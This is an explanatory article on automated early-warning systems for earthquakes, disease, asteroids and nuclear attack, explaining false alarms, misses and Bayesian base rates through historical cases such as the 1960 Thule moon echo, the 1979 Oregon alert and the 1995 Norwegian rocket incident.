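# Automated global early-warning systems: false alarms, overreaction and missed threats

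## What automated early-warning systems do and how they can fail

An automated early-warning system is a network of sensors and computers that detects signs of a coming disaster and issues a warning before the harm occurs. Governments, companies and international bodies run such systems for missile attacks, earthquakes, disease outbreaks, asteroids and nuclear tests. Some cover one region, and a few cover the whole planet. Warning times range from a few seconds before an earthquake's strong shaking to several years before an asteroid could strike.

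These systems can also do harm by mistaking something harmless for a threat, or by setting off a response that does more damage than the threat would have. If the response is as destructive as the threat, a system built to protect the planet could itself cause a disaster. How much this risk matters depends on the alternative, because people who have no warning, or who refuse to believe one, may fail to act when the threat is real.

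### The chain from sensor to response

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates on the American West Coast, detects earthquakes that have already begun and does not predict them, according to the USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview*. The fastest waves from a rupture travel at about 3.7 miles a second and generally do not shake the ground hard. The damaging waves follow at about 2.5 miles a second. Seismometers near the fault register the fast waves, computers estimate the earthquake's location and size within seconds, and people farther away can get an alert before the strong shaking reaches them.

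Other warning systems have much the same parts. Sensors supply the data. A seismometer records ground motion, and an infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor. Disease-warning systems rely largely on text. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses software that collects material from news, social media, government websites and expert blogs. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how language-processing tools help WHO staff screen this material for signs of unusual illness.

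The system then interprets the readings using a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the danger looks like, what else could look like it and, if there is an adversary, what that adversary intends. American missile-warning satellites around 1980 compared each burst of heat with infrared signatures from earlier Soviet missiles. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) pointed out that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground gave similar signatures, so identifying a missile also required recognising these other sources.

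The system then compares its interpretation with an alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which it raises an alarm. This threshold is hard to set. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without burying the command posts in irrelevant data, a balance they called "a continuing problem". Earthquake warning systems also have very little time to decide. Google's system uses Android phones as small seismometers. In *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Google engineer Stogaitis (2025) notes that the first seconds of an earthquake carry little information, but each second spent waiting for more shortens the warning by a second.

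At the confirmation stage, people or machines compare the alarm with other evidence. WHO analysts can discard a report, monitor it for up to a week or two, or ask the country concerned to verify it. One reason for checking is that a rumour can do damage by itself. In *Rumors of disease in the global village*, Grein, Kamara and colleagues (2000) wanted unsubstantiated reports identified partly to spare countries unnecessary economic losses. Another reason is that false alarms can quickly overwhelm the people and systems doing the surveillance. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* cites this risk as a reason to keep humans involved in the checking.

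A confirmed alarm can still be wrong, so deciding whether to respond means weighing the harm of acting against the harm of waiting, which sensors don't measure. The action threshold is the probability of a real threat above which responding is expected to do less harm than waiting. It need not equal the alarm threshold. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of organisations and astronomers, uses different thresholds for different steps. According to minutes from IAWN (2025), the threshold for notifying the United Nations and space agencies is a 1% chance of impact, and the threshold for planning on the ground is 10%. The final step is the response, which carries out an order to change something outside the system, such as braking a train, evacuating a town or having bomber crews start their engines.

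Several of these parts can fail together. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert announced a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The preliminary analysis in the USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of the same communications problem between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth was faulty, and the fifth picked up local noise in a built-up area. The processing centre interpreted the five signals as one earthquake, and the software safeguards against such signals failed to stop the alert.

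### Errors of detection and errors of response

A false alarm is an alert issued when there is no threat, as happened in Carson City. A miss is a threat that triggers no alert, though misses are often partial. In the second of the two great earthquakes that struck Türkiye in February 2023, Google's phone network detected the shaking but badly underestimated it. The network sent nearly four million mild alerts but only about 8,158 of the urgent "Take Action" kind, Android Authority reported. When Google's engineers later simulated the disaster with updated algorithms, the simulation produced 10 million urgent alerts.

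Errors can also occur in the response. An overreaction does more harm than the threat warranted, and an underreaction is too weak or too late for a real threat. The table sorts outcomes by whether the threat was real and how people or machines responded.

| | Threat present | Threat absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Response made** | Protection, if the response fits the threat; overreaction if it does more harm than the threat warranted; underreaction if it is too weak or too late | Overreaction, trivial or catastrophic depending on what the response does |
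| **Response withheld** | Underreaction | Correct restraint, even if an alarm sounded |

The table judges by result. Someone who acts on good evidence that later proves wrong may have chosen sensibly and still done needless harm.

The table has no row or column for the alarm because an alarm does not settle the outcome. A false alarm on 3 October 1979, for example, led to no overreaction. At four in the morning, one of three radars on the US West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, written to Brzezinski the same day, Odom (1979) observed that the duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call that would have brought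 in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. The officers considered starting one. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radar had picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit.

Even a correct alarm can lead to a harmful overreaction, which better sensors would not prevent. For example, a country's sensors might detect a single missile fired by accident, and its leaders might start a nuclear war by responding with their whole arsenal. On a smaller scale, a country can suffer more from its neighbours' reaction to a real disease outbreak than from the disease itself. According to Hamblion and colleagues, WHO's initial risk assessments consider the risk of trade or travel restrictions as well as the risk of international spread.

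### Three degrees of automation

Automated early-warning systems vary widely in how much they do by themselves. A system may only report a finding, leaving people to interpret it and decide what to do. It may also recommend a response that someone can still refuse, or it may carry out the response itself.

The networks with the widest reach mostly report threats rather than respond to them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the world for nuclear explosions, and its computers automatically compile lists of suspected events. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* says that some entries on these lists are not real and that some real events are missing. Analysts therefore review every event on the automatic list, discarding false ones and adding missed ones, before the reviewed bulletin reaches member states. The International Asteroid Warning Network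 (IAWN) likewise passes information to governments, which would have to plan any response themselves. WHO's process is slower still. In an example from Hamblion and colleagues, an analyst spots a news article about deaths that look like cholera, the WHO country office confirms it the next day, and a fuller risk assessment takes another two or three days before WHO formally informs its members.

The strongest alert from Google's Android earthquake system takes over the phone's screen and plays a loud sound. The most common response among people who received one was to drop, cover and hold on. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system has sent alerts in 98 countries, with about 60 earthquakes and 18 million alerts a month. In a Turkish earthquake in April 2025, the first alert went out 8 seconds after the ground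 began to move, too soon for a person to check it first, although each phone's owner could still decide whether to act on it.

Cal OES's *ShakeAlert Case Study* (2022) describes how Metrolink, the commuter railway of southern California, connected ShakeAlert to its train-control system so that an alert automatically slows or stops trains. This is easy to defend because seconds matter and a needless stop mostly just delays passengers.

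*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) describes the Soviet nuclear launch system Perimeter as semi-automatic. Perimeter let a few officers in a bunker send launch orders once certain conditions held, such as nuclear detonations and lost contact with the leadership. The global protective systems now in dispute would likewise go beyond reporting, with a machine acting on its own assessment of a threat to everyone.

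### American missile warning around 1980

The best-documented warning system is the one the United States ran at the end of the 1970s. Its centre was NORAD, the US-Canadian command that gathers and assesses missile-warning data for North America, which operated from a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its assessments to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, in case the Pentagon was lost. NORAD's computers sent out warnings automatically, and according to a memorandum to President Carter published by the National Security Archive, the recipients included command centres in Canada and the United Kingdom.

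Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile as a solid object. Engineers called this dual phenomenology. Two sensors that rely on different physics should rarely make the same mistake. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which monitored the coasts for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four command posts. All other sensors sent their data only to NORAD, which passed on the results. An officer at SAC could therefore compare the sensors' own data on a submarine attack with NORAD's analysis of it.

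Early warning left leaders little time to respond. A land-based intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes from launch to impact, and satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' notice of it. The older radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System gave about 15. A radar system of the late 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines near the coast, according to the National Security Archive. Brzezinski estimated that a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes Odom telling Brzezinski that the false warning off Oregon had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Submarine missiles could also destroy much of the warning network, which is one reason planners were interested in launch on warning, the firing of missiles after detecting an attack but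 before any warhead has landed.

When data looked threatening or merely odd, the four posts conferred, on a ladder with three rungs.

The lowest-level conference was the Missile Display Conference, in which duty officers evaluated what the sensors had picked up. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. They counted another 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 that dealt with possible threats to North America, or roughly two a week over the 18 months. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat.

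If he thought a threat possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It could also direct first steps to help the forces survive an attack. Hart and Goldwater list four such conferences for 1979 and 1980. The falling rocket body led to one, and NORAD's own computer and communications equipment caused two, in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980. The other followed a Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980, when sensors detected four missiles fired from near the Kuril Islands. One missile's "fan" of possible impact points included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, adds a fifth conference on 6 June 1980, but Hart and Goldwater's account of that day does not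 include one.

The highest level was the Missile Attack Conference, which would have brought in the President. Nobody had ever convened one by the time the two senators reported. SAC could take precautions without waiting for these conferences, and on both June days its duty controllers sent bomber crews to start their engines. Anything beyond that needed a human order, so this was a system that reported, in the terms used above.

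### Why the evidence is mostly nuclear

Among warning systems whose alarms could affect the survival of civilisation, those for nuclear attack have the longest and by far the best-documented record. It goes back at least to October 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. Declassified material now includes memoranda, chronologies and the remarks of people who were on the telephone at the time.

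The lessons apply only partly across asteroid and attack warning, because an asteroid follows its orbit whatever anyone does, whereas an enemy can hide, deceive and attack the sensors. Officers had coped well with stray data, but Hart and Goldwater worried in 1980 that the same officers might not have coped with a real attack that arrived just behind it.

The time available to respond also differs. On 29 January 2025, IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) gave asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Less than four weeks later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) cut the figure to 0.004%. The first notification came nearly eight years before the possible impact, and the main response needed in the meantime was more observation. A network with that much time can use a threshold of 1%, even though most of the asteroids that trigger an alarm at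 that level should miss the Earth.

The largest difference between nuclear and natural threats is the harm done by responding to a false alarm. Retaliating against an attack that never happened would cause the catastrophe the warning system exists to prevent, while quarantining a town or tracking an asteroid by mistake would do far less harm. A careless reader of the nuclear record would therefore overestimate the danger of overreacting to natural threats. The record may also understate the danger of automation, because in the American cases people stood between the alarm and the weapons. It does not directly show how a machine with the authority to respond would have handled the same alarms.

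## Why most alarms about rare disasters are false

The officers who hesitated over the reported missile off Oregon in 1979 had good reason to doubt the warning even before anyone identified the rocket body. Nuclear attacks almost never happen and sensor errors happen regularly, so any given warning of an attack is probably an error. The same is true of warnings of other rare disasters, even when the equipment is very good. The size of this effect can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

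### The probability that an alarm is real

The calculation uses three quantities. The base rate, r, is the number of real threats a year. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the system raises an alarm for a real threat. The false-alarm rate, f, is the number of false alarms a year.

For a true alarm, a threat has to occur and the system has to detect it, so the chance of one in any short stretch of time is proportional to r × d. The chance of a false alarm is proportional to f. Bayes' rule divides the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm at all:

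probability that an alarm is real = (r × d) / (r × d + f)

The length of the stretch cancels out because it appears in every term. The formula assumes that threats are rare, so false alarms can occur during almost the whole year.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a real attack happens on average once every 10,000 years, and a system detects 99.9% of attacks but raises a serious false alarm once every five years. Over 10,000 years, it would produce about one true alarm and 2,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 2,000 would be real. The table also covers a crisis, in which attacks come at a rate of one every 10 years, and a better system that raises a tenth as many false alarms.

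| Chance that an alarm is real | One false alarm in 5 years | One false alarm in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm** (attacks at 1 in 10,000 a year) | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 | 0.5% |
| **Crisis** (attacks at 1 in 10 a year) | 33% | 83% |

The detection rate hardly affects these figures. Even a system that caught every attack would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each true one. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but an alarm in calm times would be as likely true as false only if the system raised just one false alarm in about 10,000 years, a rate no operator could demonstrate from experience.

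A reliable sensor can still produce unreliable alarms. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that in October 1960, when radar in Greenland picked up the moon, NORAD's warning system indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Such a figure can be the probability of an attack only if it accounts for how rarely attacks happen.

### The same screen in calm and in crisis

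Both rows of the table describe the same equipment. An officer should be almost sure that a given display is an error in an ordinary week, but should take the same display very seriously in a crisis. Whether a 1-in-3 chance justifies a response also depends on the harm done by acting and by waiting.

An attack before a crisis ends can still be unlikely when the crisis rate is high. The supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that American forces spent 30 days on heightened alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At a rate of 1 in 10 a year, the chance of an attack in 30 days is about 0.8%, and the chance of a serious false alarm in the illustration is about 1.6%. Most such crises would pass with neither, but an alarm that did sound would have a 1-in-3 chance of being real.

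Nobody can measure the base rate of nuclear attack, so people have to judge it. In the American system, this judgement came from strategic intelligence, meaning reports on an adversary's intentions and preparations. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the prior probability in Bayes' rule, the estimate made before the sensor data arrive. They quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence could already supply one, and a false alarm from a single type of sensor could supply the other. According to Blair, NORAD was also worried enough about sabotage of its sensors to justify treating an unexplained outage during a crisis as a sign of attack.

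Under Bayes' rule, an alarm deserves more weight when tension rises. But these procedures also accepted weaker evidence, which would increase the number of false alarms. If the looser standard in the illustration let through ten times as many false alarms, or two a year, an alarm in the crisis would be real about 1 time in 21 instead of 1 in 3. Russian procedures partly allowed for this. In a crisis, Russian radars could generate a missile-attack signal without the satellites, but the criteria could be somewhat stricter and the tracking time somewhat longer.

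A wrong estimate of the base rate can cause an overreaction even if every sensor works as designed. If leaders believe the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 a year when it is really 1 in 10,000, they would give each alarm a 33% chance of being real when the correct figure is 0.05%. Better equipment that reduced false alarms to one in 50 years would make this mistake less frequent, but leaders would then put the chance that an alarm was real at 83%. Conversely, leaders who still assume the rate for calm periods during a real crisis would dismiss a warning that has a 1-in-3 chance of being true.

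A sensor that detected only real missiles wouldn't solve this problem, because a missile in flight isn't necessarily an attack. In March 1980, sensors correctly detected four missiles that the Soviet Union had fired from near the Kuril Islands. Deciding that they were part of an exercise required some judgment of how likely an attack was.

Tension also affects how people connect separate reports. Borning retells Paul Bracken's account of the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American military headquarters in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, and there were also reports of 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that these events might trigger NATO's war plan, which then meant a single massive nuclear attack on the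 Soviet Union. The jets were swans, the fighters were part of an escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

Four reports in one night, each unlikely on its own, are weaker evidence than they seem, because a worldwide network collects so many reports that some will coincide by chance. In a crisis, people are also more inclined to see a pattern in such coincidences. Borning thought the officers monitoring the warning systems of the 1980s would similarly be less ready to blame a computer error at a time of great tension.

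### The trade-off between false alarms and misses

An operator could eliminate false alarms by requiring so much evidence that the alarm never went off, but the system would then miss every real disaster.

An early-warning system can score each event its sensors detect by how closely it resembles an attack. Most harmless events score low, but a few odd ones score high. Real attacks usually score higher, but some are faint or unusual enough that their scores overlap with those of harmless events. The system raises an alarm for every event that scores above a threshold, so a harmless event above it is a false alarm and an attack below it is a miss. Because the scores overlap, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, while raising it causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

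The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes 2,000 harmless events a year and two bell-shaped piles of equal width. It gives the distance between their centres in standard deviations, the usual measure of a bell curve's spread.

| Distance between the piles | False alarms a year if the system misses 1 attack in 1,000 | False alarms a year if it misses 1 attack in 100 |
|---|---|---|
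| 4 | 363 | 94 |
| 5 | 56 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.24 |

Better sensors move the piles further apart, which corresponds to moving down the table. Going from a distance of 4 to 5 can reduce both misses and false alarms. But the operator still has to choose between the columns at the new distance, where accepting ten times as many misses cuts false alarms by a factor of about seven.

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes the same conflict in decisions about retaliation. The military wants to avoid both failing to retaliate against a real attack and retaliating when there is none. Marsh argues that no policy can make one error less likely without making the other more likely. That is true for a fixed body of evidence, but better evidence can make both less likely.

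The bell curves also make attacks look easier to distinguish from harmless events than they really are. The most troublesome harmless events are the strange ones nobody planned for, such as a moonrise, and these can resemble an attack more closely than any smooth curve would suggest. More sensitive sensors also detect more harmless events, so part of the improvement is used up in sorting through them. An intelligent enemy can also make an attack harder to recognise, which moves the curve for real attacks back towards the one for harmless events.

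Waiting for more evidence also helps separate real alarms from false ones, but it uses up time. In Marsh's model of a missile launched from a submarine about 1,000 miles offshore, a ground radar confirms the satellite's detection between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. The missile lands after 12 minutes, and a retaliatory launch takes at least three, so the decision must be made within nine minutes. The earliest confirmation leaves everyone involved 3.5 minutes to decide, while the latest comes half a minute after the deadline. A missile on a low, flat path delays the confirmation, so an attacker could use one to force the defender to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late.

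### The American record from 1977 to 1983

Marsh reproduces NORAD figures that give an idea of how many events a real system has to sort. The first column of numbers counts routine Missile Display Conferences, the next counts those about a possible threat to North America, and the last counts Threat Assessment Conferences.

| Year | Routine | Possible threat | Threat Assessment Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
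| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years this comes to 17,796 routine conferences, 999 about possible threats and six Threat Assessment Conferences. None concerned an attack. The 1979 figures match Hart and Goldwater's. Barrett and colleagues put Missile Display Conferences at between 43 and 255 a year, which matches the column for possible threats. The range is 1,079 to 3,964 a year with the routine conferences included.

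How often the system raised a false alarm depends on what counts as an alarm. Earlier, Sennott and Crissey had counted every conference about a possible threat and built models in which the growing number of conferences made accidental war more likely. Marsh objected that duty officers resolve these events by ordinary procedures. She counted only displays that wrongly showed missiles heading for territory the United States defends, and treated the six Threat Assessment Conferences as the false alarms.

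This choice greatly changes the formula's result. At the illustration's calm rate of attack, the chance that a conference about a possible threat concerned a real attack would be about 1 in 1.4 million. For a Threat Assessment Conference, it would be about 1 in 8,600. The chances differ because the officers discarded all but six of the 999 events, which made each remaining event about 167 times more likely to be a real attack, provided they would never have discarded one.

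Marsh gives three ordinary reasons for the rise in possible threats from 43 to 255 a year. NORAD had begun using more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. A change of procedure also partly explains why there were no Threat Assessment Conferences after 1980. By the time Marsh wrote, NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site couldn't confirm a launch, whereas earlier he might have called the conference anyway. This in effect raised the threshold for calling a conference, but no one can tell from the record whether it made a missed attack more likely, because no attack came.

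For the same reason, nobody knows the true detection rate. NORAD tracked Soviet missile tests and used them to evaluate its equipment, but a test of one or a few missiles is a poor guide to how the network would perform in a mass attack aimed partly at the network itself.

Even the small numbers in the last column are uncertain. On 21 June 1978 the Pentagon's command centre convened a Threat Assessment Conference at 4:42 p.m. It ended seven minutes later, when NORAD found a computer mistake in the system for a radar in North Dakota. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, a note to Brzezinski written that day, called it the third such conference of the year, but NORAD's figure for the whole year is two. The White House and NORAD may have counted differently, or one of them may have been wrong.

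Odom's reason for doubting that alarm is a good example of Bayesian reasoning. The North Dakota radar was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence, so the satellites and northern radars should already have detected a real attack. Odom thought an attack very unlikely from the start because all of them would have had to miss it.

Marsh also treats the Threat Assessment Conferences as more alike than they were. She writes that in each case the sensor site's display showed no sign of a launch. But in October 1979 a radar had detected a real object. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*, a release of documents from the Carter presidential library, places that radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon. Her description also doesn't fit March 1980, when the missiles were real. The six conferences therefore don't give a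 clean rate for any one type of error.

Errors from inside the system are even harder to count. According to Hart and Goldwater, all 3,703 routine conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 followed either something physical that the sensors detected or a change to the sensors. Computers and communications equipment also sometimes sent false information without any outside cause. NORAD kept no records of these incidents before June 1980, when faults of this type twice sent bomber crews to their aircraft. Its spokesmen estimated that such incidents had happened two or three times a year, but nobody can check that estimate.

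No comparable count exists for the Soviet Union. In 1987, Borning could not establish whether the Soviet warning system had produced similar failures, and Barrett and colleagues could later cite only two serious incidents on the Soviet or Russian side, in 1983 and 1995. Any estimate of the probability of accidental war has to rely on this uneven record.

### BioWatch and the meaning of a false positive

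Civilian systems face the same problem. BioWatch, which the US Department of Homeland Security launched in 2003, is designed to detect biological attacks. Its collectors draw air through filters in more than 30 American cities, and laboratories test the filters for DNA from a short list of dangerous microbes. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2015 that the laboratories found such DNA 149 times between 2003 and 2014. Officials linked none of these findings to an attack. Some of the microbes, and close relatives with similar DNA, live naturally in the environment, so a filter can pick them up even when nobody has released them.

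The cities had installed the collectors to detect an attack, and as warnings of an attack all 149 results were false alarms. Officials objected to the term "false positive". Alexander Garza, then the department's chief medical officer, argued in 2012 that the programme had never had one, since the tests had correctly found DNA that was present. That is a reasonable defence of the laboratories. More accurate DNA tests alone would not prevent these false alarms, because even a perfect test would find a natural microbe on the filter. Telling a natural microbe from a weapon takes other evidence, such as whether neighbouring collectors also found it and whether people are falling ill. In 2021 the department was still trying to develop a replacement for BioWatch.

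## Threat models that are wrong about nature or about an adversary

BioWatch's laboratories correctly identified the microbes on the filters, but the microbes had not come from an attack. Several of the best-known nuclear false alarms began similarly. Radar detected a real object, such as the moon or a research rocket, and the people or computers interpreting the signal mistook it for an attack because their threat model left out the true cause.

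To judge how strongly a signal points to an attack, engineers have to list the harmless things that could also produce it. A cause missing from the list is in effect treated as impossible. A radar echo that nothing on the list can explain looks almost certain to be an attack, even though the equipment is working.

### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

The US Air Force expected its northern radars to pick up some harmless objects. The 1957 requirement for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) called for radars that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Ray's official Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. Ray's summary of the requirement doesn't mention the moon.

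The first site, at Thule in Greenland, had four fixed antennas, each 400 feet wide. Each antenna sent out two flat, fan-shaped radar beams, one aimed 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A missile climbing over the Arctic would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path from the readings. The plans also included tracking radars, which could swivel to follow a single object and so reduce false alarms. Money was short, so the Air Force opened Thule without a tracker. Construction of one began in October 1960 and finished in July 1961.

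On 5 October 1960, days after the site went into service, the rising moon crossed the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. NORAD's command post received an alarm at level five, the highest at the time.

The moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away, and the Thule scanners had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles. The confusion probably arose because radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. An echo from the edge of the scanners' range returns in about three hundredths of a second, while an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and a receiver that matches the late echo to a recent pulse will place the moon a few thousand miles away.

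NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed it. The 20-minute gap between the fans was another clue, since planners expected a missile's whole flight to take only 33 to 46 minutes. Other accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways, and Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats Borning's figure of 99.9% certainty. Ray, as an Air Force historian, had reason to make the episode sound routine, just as Time had reason to make it exciting, but his account of how quickly the alarm was dismissed is easier to believe because he gives a specific technical reason.

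Engineers then changed the system so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer. The next false alarms came from electrical interference at the site, some of it from vehicles driving near the antennas and some from test equipment for the receivers. The Air Force fitted the vehicles with suppressors and confined the test equipment to screened rooms. After that, satellites and their fragments began setting off alarms by crossing both fans, and engineers installed a fix in July 1961. All three repairs worked, according to Ray, but each came only after a cause missing from the threat model had produced false alarms.

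### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967, a huge solar flare sent out a burst of radio noise that interfered with the BMEWS radars, and the military mistook the interference for deliberate jamming. Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning sensors as a potential act of war, since an attacker would want to blind the radars before launching.

*The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, reconstructs what happened from solar observations, military histories and participants' memories. At 606 megahertz, the solar radio burst was the strongest recorded up to then. Nobody was measuring the sun at 440 megahertz, the frequency the radars used, but Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the noise was extremely strong there too. The Arctic had nearly 24-hour daylight, and the low sun was in view of all three BMEWS sites. Thule's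 radar was particularly well aligned with it.

Radar operators in the Second World War had also blamed the enemy for interference that turned out to come from the sun, so this cause was already known by 1967. By then the Air Force had a solar forecasting unit inside Cheyenne Mountain that regularly briefed NORAD. The forecasters used reports from solar observatories to persuade senior officers that the sun was the likely source, which National Geographic reports took about ten minutes. According to an Air Force account from the early 1980s, the weather service told NORAD about the storm as it happened, but outside agencies knew nothing of it and made "uninformed decisions".

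How close this came to disaster is less certain. Knipp and colleagues rely partly on recollections and on online tributes to Colonel C. K. Anderson, who led the forecasters and died in 2015. They conclude that bombers were in position to take off but did not. According to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*, there are no detailed accounts of what each bomber base did, though some crews seem to have reached the runway.

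Knipp and colleagues also argue that the storm would have made airborne bombers very hard to recall by radio, and that crews would have completed their mission unless clearly recalled. This is doubtful, because SAC's "positive control" procedure required bombers to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. Losing radio contact should therefore have stopped an attack. A mass take-off could still have alarmed the Soviet Union at a tense time, less than two weeks before the Six-Day War.

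The Air Force expanded its space-weather staff over the next two years and began forecasting disturbances in the upper atmosphere around the clock. In July 2002, after another large flare, a radar site reported that it had "painted multiple inbounds". Radio noise from the sun had produced false images of incoming objects. Forecasters were already watching the flare and had issued a warning. Operators still have to consider both solar interference and jamming, because an enemy could jam the radars during a real solar storm.

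### The radar at Mount Hebo, October 1979

The missile reported off Oregon on 3 October 1979 may have been a subtler error, in which the system had information about the true cause but failed to recognise it. Odom told Brzezinski that the duty officer did not escalate to the more urgent conference call because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom could have put Brzezinski and the President on the line at once, but he thought the data too uncertain for either man to reach a confident decision.

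A few weeks earlier, the North Dakota radar had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit. The same explanation seemed to fit the Oregon alarm at first, but two days after that alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet space object look less probable. The investigators had found no malfunction, and the radar's software was supposed to tell falling objects from submarine-launched missiles. Odom thought the cause might stay uncertain indefinitely.

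A year later, Hart and Goldwater blamed a falling rocket body without qualification. Their explanation is probably the better one, since it drew on another year's investigation. If it is right, the software misclassified an object that its designers had planned for. Falling debris is hard to classify because it departs from the predictable schedule of a stable orbit and comes down on a path more like a warhead's. The radar was an old model, nicknamed "Fuzzy-7", and the Air Force was already planning to replace it with Pave Paws.

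### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but this one, a Black Brant XII, was much bigger and roughly the size of an American Trident II submarine missile, according to the Nuclear Museum.

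Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected what looked like a four-stage missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) explains that the radar's limited resolution let them determine only that the rocket's altitude and speed resembled a Trident's. In an interview for Frontline's *russian roulette*, Bruce Blair said that Trident submarines sometimes patrolled the Norwegian and Barents Seas and that Russian planners feared them more than any other weapon. The Russian military therefore always took an unidentified launch there seriously.

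Norway had given notice of the flight, but the radar crews never received it. On 21 December the scientists asked their foreign ministry to tell neighbouring countries that a launch would take place between 15 January and 10 February. The crews couldn't have known from the notice which morning to expect the rocket, but they would have had a harmless explanation for what they saw.

The duty general passed the alert to the highest levels of government, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The briefcase let him confer with his military advisers and review the situation. The rocket flew on without harming anyone, and the alarm ended.

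Accounts differ on almost every other part of the incident. The Nuclear Museum states that the notice never reached Russian officials, most likely because of a bureaucratic error. Another common account is that it reached Moscow but someone there failed to pass it on. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described the mission the next day as "previously announced", which fits either version. The difference matters for preventing a repeat because it determines whether the fault lay in international notification or inside the Russian government.

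Sources also disagree about where the Russians thought the rocket was going. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* calls the incident a "major malfunction" of the warning system, in which the Russians briefly believed that a missile was heading towards them. Forden writes that the rocket was flying away from Russia and that the warning system was "functioning perfectly". His account fits the known flight path better and explains the alarm without a malfunction.

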